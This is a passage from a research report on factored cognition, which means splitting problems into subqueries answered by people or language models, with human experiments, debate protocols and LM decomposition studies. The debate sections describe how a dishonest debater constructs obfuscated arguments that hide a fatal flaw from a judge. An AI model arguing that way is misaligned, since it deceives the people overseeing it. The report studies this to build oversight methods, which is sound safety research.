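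Reading took up much of the time. One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the full ten minutes to read it. On another problem, players spent whole turns tidying the notes for those who came after. The same player made his best progress when the notes included a specific job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the full problem. Such a job is a self-contained subtask in Ought's sense, but someone who understood the problem had to think of it first.

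Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on Project Euler problems than one person working alone. It wrote "probably" because it ran no controlled comparison. A few of the volunteers did much of the work, and players might have developed better strategies with practice. The relay was also a chain in which each player could read the entire problem and all the notes, whereas the hypothesis describes a tree of people who see only their own part. Ought built separate software for such trees in 2019.

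### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues), published by Ought in January 2020, tested whether participants could check an argument that somebody else had already split up, without seeing the whole argument.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or at least 90% confident that it was false, and then built a case for the claim even if they believed it was false. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, the case consisted of short quotations from the review. At depth 2, it consisted of several subclaims, each with its own quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

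Each judge saw one step and gave a probability. For the top step of a depth-2 argument, this was the probability that the main claim was true if all the subclaims were true. For a lower step, it was the probability that the subclaim was true, given the quotations. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to make similar estimates. At least four judges rated every step. Ought combined the ratings for each step into one number and accepted the main claim only if every step passed a threshold.

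Without any argument, the judges were guessing. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 claims right. The table shows that arguments helped.

| Depth | Steps per argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 4.2 on average | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

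For comparison, calling every claim false would be right 51% of the time. Depth 2 closed a little under a third of the gap between the depth-0 score and the score of the experts' own verdicts. This figure is only loosely comparable to the share of the gap recovered, and it overstates the method's performance because Ought chose the pooling rule for each depth after seeing the data. Each time, it picked the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

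At depth 2, the rule took almost the lowest rating that any judge gave a step and rejected the argument if that rating was below about 23%, so one very sceptical judge could in effect veto a claim. When Ought used the median judge's rating and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. An intermediate rule gave 59%. Nobody could have known beforehand which rule to use, so accuracy on a new set of claims might well be closer to these figures.

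The choice of rule mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They were also credulous, giving most steps an average rating above 50%, even those supporting false claims that the experts had made up. More judges per step would reduce the random disagreement, but not the shared tendency to believe.

Requiring every step to pass protects against false conclusions, but it also rejects many true claims unless the check is very accurate. If judges pass each sound step 80% of the time, independently of the other steps, a sound four-step argument passes only 41% of the time, and a longer one passes less often.

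The results do not show that a second layer of splitting helped. The difference between 65% and 69% is one or two claims, and Ought says it cannot tell the two depths apart. Some of the depth-2 judges also saw more text. The experiment therefore provides no support for the central prediction of factored cognition, that deeper trees can handle harder questions.

Ought's analysis of the errors is more informative than the scores. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, "rich kids" and "slumming brats", made them sound like teenagers. A reader of the whole review would have realised that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, partly because one of them had graduated from college. But the clues were spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200. Irony caused similar errors. A judge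 who saw only the quotation might think the claim more than 60% likely to be true, while someone who read the full text would put it below 10%.

The most common failure was that judges overlooked missing evidence. This happened in eight of nine false claims that Ought examined after they passed under one of the pooling rules. One of the eight was the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that he was glad the film had spread, but he admired it for its art. Each subclaim looked relevant, and it was easy to miss that together they did not prove the claim.

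Someone orchestrating a predictor faces these problems too. A subquery that leaves out a necessary fact can get a confident but wrong answer, and the person who wrote it may not know the fact was necessary. The predictor could at least read the entire review with every subquery, if the designer allows it. This would no longer be factored decomposition in the strict sense, but the limit on context is separate from the ban on written reasoning.

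The results probably also overstate how well the method works, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited short arguments. Ought suggested several fixes, including rebuttals in the writer's own words and smaller steps in larger trees, but had not tried them.

### Programming from a prepared design

Programmers have had more success with small pieces of work when someone prepared them in advance. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers work for four hours on a small JavaScript service for an online shop. Half were randomly assigned to work alone on ordinary tasks from an issue tracker. The others worked in crowds of seven on microtasks, which are short jobs that come with all the information a worker needs. For example, a developer might receive a description of one function and a partly finished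 version of it, and have to identify, test and write one more behaviour.

Developers with microtasks submitted their first piece of work after 44 minutes on average, compared with 164 minutes for those who worked alone. The microtask developers then each got less done per hour, by a factor of 1.3, but a crowd of seven still produced 5.76 times as much as a single developer. Four reviewers, who didn't know which code came from which group, found no significant difference in quality, but with only two crowds, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

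Losing about a quarter of each person's output is a small loss compared with the relay's results. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose, but the microtask developers had several advantages that the relay players lacked. Somebody had defined the service's functions and data types before they started. Tests and reviews checked each contribution, which makes a one-line bug less likely to survive. The same people also stayed for four hours, so they could learn about the project from one job to the next, which a predictor in a fresh context cannot do.

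Aghayi and LaToza did not measure the effort of preparing the design, which is the most demanding part for an outside loop because the orchestrator has to do it for each new problem. The experiment shows that developers can carry out a good split with little effort, but not how hard it is to find one. A web service is also an easy case, because programmers already write it as a set of separate functions.

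### Whether hard problems split at all

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at splitting cognitive problems in general, and that anyone who had worked in a company should have predicted the result of the relay. He called his essay an uncharitable rant and said it was deliberately one-sided, but the argument drew serious replies.

Wentworth argues that businesses would profit enormously from dividing intellectual work cleanly and have long tried to, yet coordination remains one of their main costs. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows what she wants and her lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would write a much better contract than the two of them together. He has seen the same with product designers and engineers. If such problems split neatly into knowing what is wanted and knowing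 how to get it, the pair should do just as well as one person who knows both.

Wentworth accepts that some problems can be split, and that assembly lines and competitive markets divide up production very effectively, but he objects to relying on splitting for everything. If a plan repeatedly splits a hard research problem into subproblems, a single one that can't be split may be enough to make the plan fail. An engineer who agreed with him described a hardware project in which the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to use a different algorithm or to correct a misunderstanding of what the customer needed. Someone who knew only about the laser would not have found either solution.

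He also expects large trees to fail in a way that small ones don't. Somebody far down the tree might ignore the question and return an urgent, persuasive message instead. The people above pass along what convinces them, so the messages that reach the top are the most convincing out of a huge number, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if everyone in the tree had good intentions.

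A participant in the relay told Wentworth that the shared document was mostly useless, and that the successes tended to come when one person ignored it and solved the whole problem alone. This account is second-hand, and it conflicts with what Ought saw on at least one solved problem, where players built quickly on earlier work. To the extent that it is true, even the four solutions are weak evidence that splitting works.

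Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, had predicted something similar before anyone played. He guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would on one of the harder problems, and that on an easier one the fifth player might ignore the first four and solve it alone. But he thought this was little evidence about AI systems. Companies employ people with different goals, who each have to learn how the organisation works, while copies of a single model could share one carefully designed procedure. Designing it would take no more work for many copies than for a few. Wentworth found this the most convincing of the replies, and thought that people should test it on humans.

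Shah also argued that if each person can ask two subquestions, a tree with 100 levels has around 2¹⁰⁰ people and might use methods that no real organisation could. The relay was tiny by comparison, and its 48 hours would not have been enough for two of the one-layer trees in Ought's thought experiment. Ought had always expected to need larger trees, with software that reuses earlier answers and automates some of the splitting. Wentworth responded that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone who expects this trend to reverse at some enormous size needs a reason.

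Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, also questioned the comparison with companies. In standard economic models, most of the inefficiency of organisations comes from people having different interests. Without those differences, the models no longer explain why large firms exist. Wentworth answered that he had worked in startups where about 20 people all wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Even people who share a goal have to find out what their colleagues know and how much work a request would make for them.

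Much of this matters less when a single human orchestrates the outside loop. She keeps the whole problem in her head, so she can notice that the trouble with the laser calls for a different algorithm, and she doesn't have to agree on anything with colleagues. But if the predictor knows far more about a field than she does, she is in the same position as the business owner in the contract example, and may not know which questions to ask to get the knowledge she needs. Wentworth also said he would be much more optimistic about splitting problems in mathematics than in anything that involves the real world.

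### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

People can divide a problem into small, sensible-looking steps and still reach a false conclusion without anyone being able to point to the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported this in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. Two people argued for different answers to a physics question in front of a judge who knew less physics. They broke their arguments into subclaims, and the debate followed one disputed subclaim at a time until the judge could decide it. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument", which contained a fatal error but no sign of where it was.

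A version of one of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and offers two subclaims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and its square root. Together these would prove the claim, so at least one is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where the smallest factor lies, and if the dishonest one chooses X well, neither debater knows this.

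The trick works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false, and it is hard to tell which. He can then defend each in the same way. Every round doubles the number of subclaims but still leaves only one false, so after ten rounds one subclaim in 1,024 is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

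Barnes and Christiano doubted that the example with prime numbers would fool anyone in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primality is much easier than finding factors. They were more worried about the physics questions. They built obfuscated arguments for all the ones they were studying, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string, and these looked much like honest arguments. An honest argument can also be long, with many steps that all have to hold. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, one side says it must contain a mistake, the other denies it, and almost every step the judge examines turns out to be fine.

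They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly, or robust enough to remain correct unless many of its steps fail. Thorough checking is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a fairly short computation that no person can follow, while a version in steps a person can judge would be too long for even the system to write out.

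An orchestrator who splits the problem herself can create the same situation without meaning to deceive anyone, by choosing subqueries that the predictor can't really answer. Every step may look almost certain while the conclusion is wrong, and the record of the loop will look just like that of a success. The danger is greater when a learned component, such as the Explainer in Scientist AI, proposes the steps and its training favours ones that seem convincing.

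### Putting the burden on the one who splits

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. In the older form of debate, one AI system splits a claim and its opponent has to find the false part. In the new form, a "prover" splits the claim, and an "estimator" only has to give a probability for each subclaim. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

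In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two subclaims a probability of 50%, which is too low to establish that the number is prime. To rescue the argument, the prover would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong. It can't do this because it doesn't know where the smallest factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a suitable way to split the problem into parts that it can solve. They also prove that an honest estimator can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover, even one that uses obfuscated arguments, without needing much more computation than that prover. Three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it by changing a definition.

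The main assumption behind the first guarantee is stability. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to hold, it is certain when every step is certain, but only 37% likely when each step is 99% likely. An argument from several overlapping pieces of evidence is much less sensitive. The honest prover needs only one stable argument for a claim, but some true claims may not have one, and then the protocol rejects them. The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument leads to a missing answer rather than a false one.

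Nobody knows how often that happens on real questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, relies on this protocol and therefore on the stability assumption. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers all existing debate protocols insufficient in at least some way. It lists as an open problem whether the estimator could use less computation, since the current bound grows with the depth of the argument and the number of subclaims at each level. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive splitting.

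Like the older form of debate, the protocol depends on systems trained to win. A human orchestrator could use part of the idea without such systems by asking the predictor for the probability of each step, lowering all the probabilities slightly, and distrusting any conclusion that no longer holds. Long mathematical proofs would usually fail this test because they depend on every step, so they need a checker that leaves no doubt about any step.

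## Experiments in which people or programs split problems for language models

The same language model can take the same test by answering directly, by reasoning in writing, and by answering subqueries in a loop run by a person or program outside the model. This comparison was not possible with Ought's volunteers. Few experiments include all three conditions, but many measure how much lower a model scores when it has to answer directly.

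### What a model loses by answering at once

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, gathered 1,218 comparisons between direct answers and chain of thought from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, such as sorting words, by 12.3 points on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. In their own tests of 14 models, the gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

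More recently, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found similar results in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which tested two small open models on 25 tasks. When prompted for only the answer, the models wrote about one token, which is close to a strict single pass. The table averages the models' scores by type of task.

| Type of task | Tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, written reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Qwen 2.5 7B, written reasoning |
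|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | 17% | 77% | 24% | 86% |
| Logic | 6 | 45% | 72% | 60% | 82% |
| Time and tracking of changes | 6 | 41% | 68% | 42% | 80% |
| Space and geometry | 2 | 39% | 60% | 56% | 74% |
| Causes, common sense and knowledge | 4 | 64% | 67% | 65% | 66% |
| Language | 4 | 61% | 67% | 62% | 69% |
| All | 25 | 46% | 69% | 52% | 77% |

One of the tracking tasks resembles the card problem. Several people swap objects, and the model has to pick who ends up with what. With seven objects, a random guess is right about 14% of the time. The two models scored 16% and 13% when they answered directly, and 45% and 74% when they reasoned in writing. On two other tasks, recommending a film and picking a humorous misspelling of a name, both models did worse with written reasoning.

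Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, got nearly the same result for one of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23% to 91% with written reasoning. Across three models with up to 32 billion parameters, written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, but less than five points on MMLU and a set of science questions. Direct accuracy fell as problems required more dependent steps, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed roughly level. This fits the theory that the number of layers limits how many results can build on one another. The science questions are weaker evidence, since the models may have seen them in training and remembered the answers.

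These models are small by 2026 standards, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to larger ones. But the gap doesn't disappear with size, since Sinha and colleagues also found it on dictionary sums in a model with a trillion parameters.

A poor direct score also doesn't prove that a model needs hundreds of words of reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied internal states from a model's written reasoning into a run in which it answered directly, and noted which states produced the correct answer. They used those states to calculate a direction for each question, then turned the direct run's last internal state towards it once, before the model wrote anything. Accuracy rose to 85% and 86%, higher than with full written reasoning, and the replies averaged 19 tokens.

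Nobody could use this method on a new question, because it requires a finished chain of thought and the correct answer. Chance may also explain some of the gain, since a few of the many states tried on a yes-or-no question will produce the right answer by luck. An average direction for a whole task didn't help.

### "Non-reasoning" models that reason

A test of direct answering only works if the model answers without writing out steps. Sprague and colleagues point out that ordinary chat systems, such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1, write out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. A model labeled "non-reasoning" usually has no separate reasoning phase before its reply, but it may still reason in the reply itself.

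To prevent this, Kurtulush asked for direct answers and cut off most replies at 32 tokens, or 64 for MATH. Those limits leave room for an answer and perhaps one or two short reasoning steps, so some replies may not be single-pass even in the loose sense.

Very low direct scores are also suspect. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the model Kimi-K2.5 correctly classified only 3% of texts as positive or negative when it answered directly, compared with 79% when it reasoned first. The researchers tried stricter output formats and concluded that the model cannot work without reasoning. But random guessing would get about half the texts right, so the 3% score seems more likely to reflect missing or unusable answers than lost ability.

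### Worked examples for GPT-3

EleutherAI, a research collective, ran one of the early tests of factored cognition on a language model. It gave GPT-3 arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, such as 5 × (4 + 2 × 3), along with ten examples solved from the innermost brackets outward. On the simplest expressions, GPT-3 got 15.4% right when it answered directly and 66.4% when it wrote out the steps as in the examples. With three levels of nesting, the scores were 1.6% and 17.2%.

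This was really a test of chain of thought, because GPT-3 wrote all the steps in one context and read them back. As a control, EleutherAI padded some of the direct prompts with spaces, so that the model had as many positions to compute with as when it wrote steps. Accuracy on the simplest expressions fell slightly, to 13.9%, so the benefit came from the content of the steps rather than the extra computation.

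In a second test, the problems defined some functions in terms of others, and GPT-3 had to find the value of one. It worked in separate calls. One call identified the simpler values it needed first, further calls computed them, and another combined the results. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 22.0% on the easiest problems and from 0.6% to 5.7% on the next level. People had designed the procedure and GPT-3 applied it, again writing out its arithmetic within each call. The error formula predicts such low scores when many unreliable steps must all succeed.

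Even with worked examples, GPT-3 never scored above 22.5% on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems on which guessing scores 20%. Splitting a problem doesn't help much if one piece still contains the difficult idea. EleutherAI suspected that the example solutions skipped the hard part, such as realising that distance equals speed times time.

### Knowing both parts but not the whole

Press and colleagues came closer to measuring what an outside loop could add. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), they asked GPT-3 models questions that combine two facts, such as "When was the inventor of dynamite born?", and also asked for each fact separately. A model may correctly answer that Alfred Nobel invented dynamite and that he was born in 1833, yet give the wrong year for the combined question.

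The compositionality gap is how often a model gets a combined question wrong when it knows both facts. It was about 40% and didn't shrink as the models got larger. A person who asked for the inventor and then for Nobel's year of birth would get all of these questions right with one extra call. She wouldn't need to know either fact, only how to divide the question, which is easy here because the grammar shows where to divide it.

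Press and colleagues used a different remedy, self-ask, in which the model writes follow-up questions and answers them before giving its final answer. This is a chain of thought in a fixed format. In one version, the model splits the problem and a search engine answers the follow-up questions, which is the reverse of the design this report covers.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot and colleagues, 2022) moved the answering into separate calls. One prompt makes the model produce the next subtask, and a program passes it to a handler. The handler may be another prompt with its own examples or ordinary software such as a search tool. If an input is too long, a handler can divide it and apply the same procedure to each half. The method did better than earlier ways of prompting GPT-3 on several tasks. People wrote the examples and chose the handlers, but the model split each new problem itself. Some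 handlers also used written reasoning.

### Fresh contexts and faithful answers

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested a relative of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about facts, elementary science and common misconceptions. Their experiment provides the most useful comparison for estimating the share of the gap recovered.

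One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the factored condition, the model wrote a list of subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. Separate calls, which did not include the original question, then answered each one, usually in a sentence. The model could revise its list based on the answers, and when it had no more subquestions, a final call chose an option. In another condition, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context.

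| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy after the user suggests a wrong answer | Answers that change when a step contains an added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 72.8% | 38.7% | |
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | 63.1% | |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 64.7% | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 72.6% | 33.6% |

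Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider direct answering with examples the fairest baseline, since all the reasoning methods had examples too. Measured from that baseline, factored decomposition recovered 33% of the gap, and the single-context version recovered 94%. Measured from direct answering without examples, factored decomposition recovered 68%. The 33% is uncertain because it rests on a gain of 2.1 points, not much larger than the sampling error for 1,200 questions.

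Factored decomposition recovered 58% of the gap from the baseline with examples on questions that combine several facts, but on elementary science questions it scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for direct answers. Some of the losses came from subquestions that nobody could have answered without seeing the original question. The model sometimes repeated such a subquestion instead of fixing it. A human orchestrator would probably notice the problem sooner. Ought's judges had a similar problem with quotations taken out of context.

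Splitting also affected faithfulness, which is how far the stated reasoning determines the answer. If the answer is already fixed before a model writes out its steps, those steps may only justify it. To test this, the researchers added a mistake to one step and had the model regenerate the later ones. The final answer changed in 9.6% of cases with chain of thought and 33.6% with factored decomposition. Cutting the reasoning short also changed the answer more often with factored decomposition.

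In another test, the user wrote that they thought a wrong answer was correct. Accuracy with chain of thought fell by 21 points, although the researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning. Factored decomposition lost only nine points and ended up with the highest accuracy of any method. The prompts for answering subquestions didn't include the suggestion unless a subquestion repeated it, so it could influence the answers less.

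For a designer, greater faithfulness partly makes up for the lower accuracy, because the list of subqueries and answers explains the system's conclusion better than this model's chain of thought did. But greater faithfulness on these measures also means that a wrong subanswer is more likely to make the final answer wrong. The study covers only one model, which is now old, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly observe how it reached its answers.

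### Programs that people repair

In all the experiments with GPT-3 and Claude, people wrote some examples and then left the model to split new problems. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert and colleagues, 2023), Ought had people supervise the process more closely. A person writes a program that answers a question through many calls to a language model, runs it on test cases, and inspects the record of every call. When an answer is wrong, she looks for the call that failed and repairs that part of the program. She may split the subtask further, give the model more context, or have it reason in writing.

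Ought tried this on three tasks that involve reading research papers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging how well participants had kept to a medical treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about papers on language processing.

The people here filled the orchestrator's role in the design, working on realistic material. The scores don't show how much splitting contributed, because the repairs also changed the context and in places added written reasoning. Nor can we calculate a share of the gap, because the starting points were simpler programs rather than direct answers. A finished program can process new papers without anyone splitting them again, which saves human time.

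### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest series of queries put to language models from outside. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that had to produce the whole solution themselves usually failed beyond five or six disks.

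In MAKER, a fixed program prompts the model for one move at a time. Each call has a fresh context containing the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the program copies both into the next prompt.

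No checker verifies the moves. Instead, the program asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

*p*^*k* ÷ (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

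For a model that is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces errors to about one in 970,000 moves, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect run over a million moves. A lead of four raises the chance to 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting can support very long runs with modest extra computation. The model in the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, made a mistake in roughly one move in a thousand, and a lead of three was enough. The program needed more than three million calls and completed the puzzle without an error.

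The method works best when each call does as little as possible. If each call made several moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if every move matched, and the expected amount of computation would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Unlike a reliable checker, voting selects a wrong answer if it is the most common one. Meyerson and colleagues therefore tried to stop replies from sharing the same mistake. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, so the program discarded any that exceeded 750, along with any in the wrong format.

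One move still took 18 votes to settle. In the sample replies for that move, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and chose an illegal move. By luck, the wrong replies recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so their votes went to two candidates instead of one.

Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the question between votes to make errors less alike. Scientist AI's Predictor always gives the same answer to the same query, so voting with it would require this rewording.

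MAKER comes close to the design in several respects. People chose the split and supplied the strategy, a simple program ran the loop, and no call included the history of the run beyond the previous move. But the calls were not single-pass, even in the loose sense. GPT-4.1 mini counts as a non-reasoning model, but its sample replies begin with step-by-step analysis, and the shortest reply in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long. After each move, the program discarded this reasoning and kept only the move and the position, so the model never had more than one step of its own reasoning in context.

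Solving the puzzle also gives little evidence about finding a good split. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can solve it. They distinguish having an insight from carrying it out, and used the puzzle to test only the carrying out. In a preliminary experiment, they let the model do the splitting as well, using votes to decide how to divide each problem. This system was 100% accurate at multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% accurate with six-digit numbers.

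### Where splitting makes things worse

*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of splitting problems, all with GPT-4o mini. In plan-and-execute methods, the model lists subtasks and separate calls carry them out. One version arranges the subtasks as a network so that independent ones can run at the same time. In another method, ReAct, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last.

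Averaged over all the benchmarks, direct answers scored 48.6, chain of thought 65.7, and the network version of plan-and-execute 69.4. The network version therefore recovered 122% of the gap between direct answers and chain of thought, but nearly all of its advantage over chain of thought came from a writing task in which the model has to work the answers to several trivia questions into a story. With five questions, chain of thought raised the score only from 46.5 to 49.6, while the network version reached 64.3. This task is easy to divide because it consists of separate facts to look up. On GSM8K and MATH, the network version recovered 96% and 94% of the gap, slightly less than chain of thought's 100%.

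On other tasks, splitting could lower scores. Plain plan-and-execute scored 82.5 on a programming benchmark, compared with 83.6 for direct answers. ReAct had the best score on that benchmark, at 89.9, but scored only 53.3 on questions that combine several facts, where direct answers scored 60.3. Splitting could also use far more tokens. On the writing task with five questions, plan-and-execute used ten times as many as the single-call method that used the most.

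Liu and colleagues then built a system that chooses a method for each question and tries another when its confidence in the result is low. It settled on a method with a single call about 85% of the time. An orchestrator could similarly split only the questions for which direct answering seems unreliable.

They also found that on MATH, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, enlarging the model that carried out the subtasks helped much more than enlarging the one that planned them. At every size, models trained to reason were also better at carrying out subtasks. These results are discouraging for the design, which gives the subtasks to a predictor that is not allowed to reason in writing. This might matter less with smaller subtasks, since a plan for a competition problem can leave quite difficult pieces.

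*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the model still more control. A program stores a very long text outside the model's context, and the model writes code to search the text, divide it up and send pieces to further model calls. This let models handle inputs up to about a hundred times longer than they can read at once. The text and the intermediate results stay outside the network, as in the design. But in some of the experiments the orchestrator was GPT-5, which reasons at length before it acts, and the designer wanted to remove that kind of written reasoning.

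### Which experiments test the design

In a full test, something other than a reasoning model would split each problem, the predictor would answer each subquery briefly, and the same predictor would also attempt the same problems directly and with chain of thought. The table shows how far each experiment meets these conditions.

| Experiment | Who split the problem | Did the answering calls write reasoning? | Direct score | Chain-of-thought score | Score with the split | Share of the gap recovered |
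|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, nested brackets | GPT-3, from worked examples | Yes, all in one context | 15.4% | 66.4% | No separate test | None to calculate |
| EleutherAI, functions | GPT-3, from worked examples | Yes | 2.8% | No test | 22.0% | Unknown |
| Press and colleagues, self-ask | The model | Yes, all in one context | Varies by dataset | Varies by dataset | No outside split | None to calculate |
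| Khot and colleagues | The model, from worked examples | In some handlers | Varies by task | Varies by task | Varies by task | No single figure |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues, factored | The model, from worked examples | No, usually one sentence | 79.7% | 86.0% | 81.8% | 33% |
| Reppert and colleagues | People, who refined a program | In some calls | No test; simpler programs scored 25%, 53% and 38% | No test | 65%, 70% and 69% | Unknown |
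| Meyerson and colleagues, 20 disks | People, in advance | Yes, briefly | No test | No test; models fail well below 20 disks | One perfect run | None to calculate |
| Liu and colleagues, network plan | The model | Probably, as chat models do by default | 48.6 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 122% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model, in some cases a reasoning model | Yes, when the model reasons | Varies by task | Varies by task | Varies by task | No single figure |

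None of these experiments meets every condition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues provide the best evidence on the predictor's part of the work because they tested short answers in fresh contexts, but the model wrote its own subquestions. Experiments by Ought and by Meyerson and colleagues tested the orchestrator's part by putting people in charge of splitting the problems, but they let the model reason within each call. Self-ask and EleutherAI's brackets are forms of chain of thought, and recursive language models move the reasoning into the orchestrator.

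Schuurmans's simulated Turing machine satisfies the rules about splitting and answering, but its steps required no knowledge, and the experiment had no benchmark score to recover.

The only estimate based on short answers is therefore the 33%, from factual questions on which written reasoning added just six points. On mathematics, where written reasoning can add 60 points, the high shares come from systems whose calls probably included it. It would be easy to start filling this gap. Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and researchers could repeat this with a prompt that allows only the move as a reply, while the program updates the position of the disks. Voting could then make up for a fairly high error rate, as long as the right move remained the most common answer.

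A test on ordinary word problems would be harder to interpret, because anyone who can divide a GSM8K problem into single calculations can also solve it. A more informative test would use problems that the orchestrator can split but can't solve alone, such as questions in a field where the predictor can supply many facts she doesn't know.

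## Proof checkers that drive a predictor one step at a time

In formal mathematics, programs already query a predictor in small steps, on problems that neither could solve alone. For each goal, the predictor outputs a tactic, and a proof checker such as Lean runs the tactic and returns what remains to be proved. Researchers have tried this on competition problems for years, and in some systems the predictor writes no reasoning in words.

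### A short theorem, tactic by tactic

In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) use a simple example, the theorem that every natural number n greater than 0 is less than 2n. Lean has a tactic that would prove this almost by itself, but they avoid it so that the steps stay visible.

Lean first displays the goal, `n > 0 → n < 2 * n`. The predictor suggests `intro h`, which assumes `n > 0` and names that assumption `h`. Lean accepts this and returns the goal `n < 2 * n`, with `h : n > 0` listed as a known fact.

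Suppose the predictor now suggests `apply h`, which uses h to prove the goal. Lean rejects it, because knowing that n is positive doesn't directly give n < 2n. Another suggestion, `cases n`, divides the problem according to whether n is zero or one more than some number n′. Lean returns two goals:

- `0 < 2 * 0`, given `0 > 0`
- `n′ + 1 < 2 * (n′ + 1)`, given `n′ + 1 > 0`

This time `apply h` closes the first goal. Since 2 × 0 is 0, the goal and h are the same statement. That statement is false, so the case can't arise.

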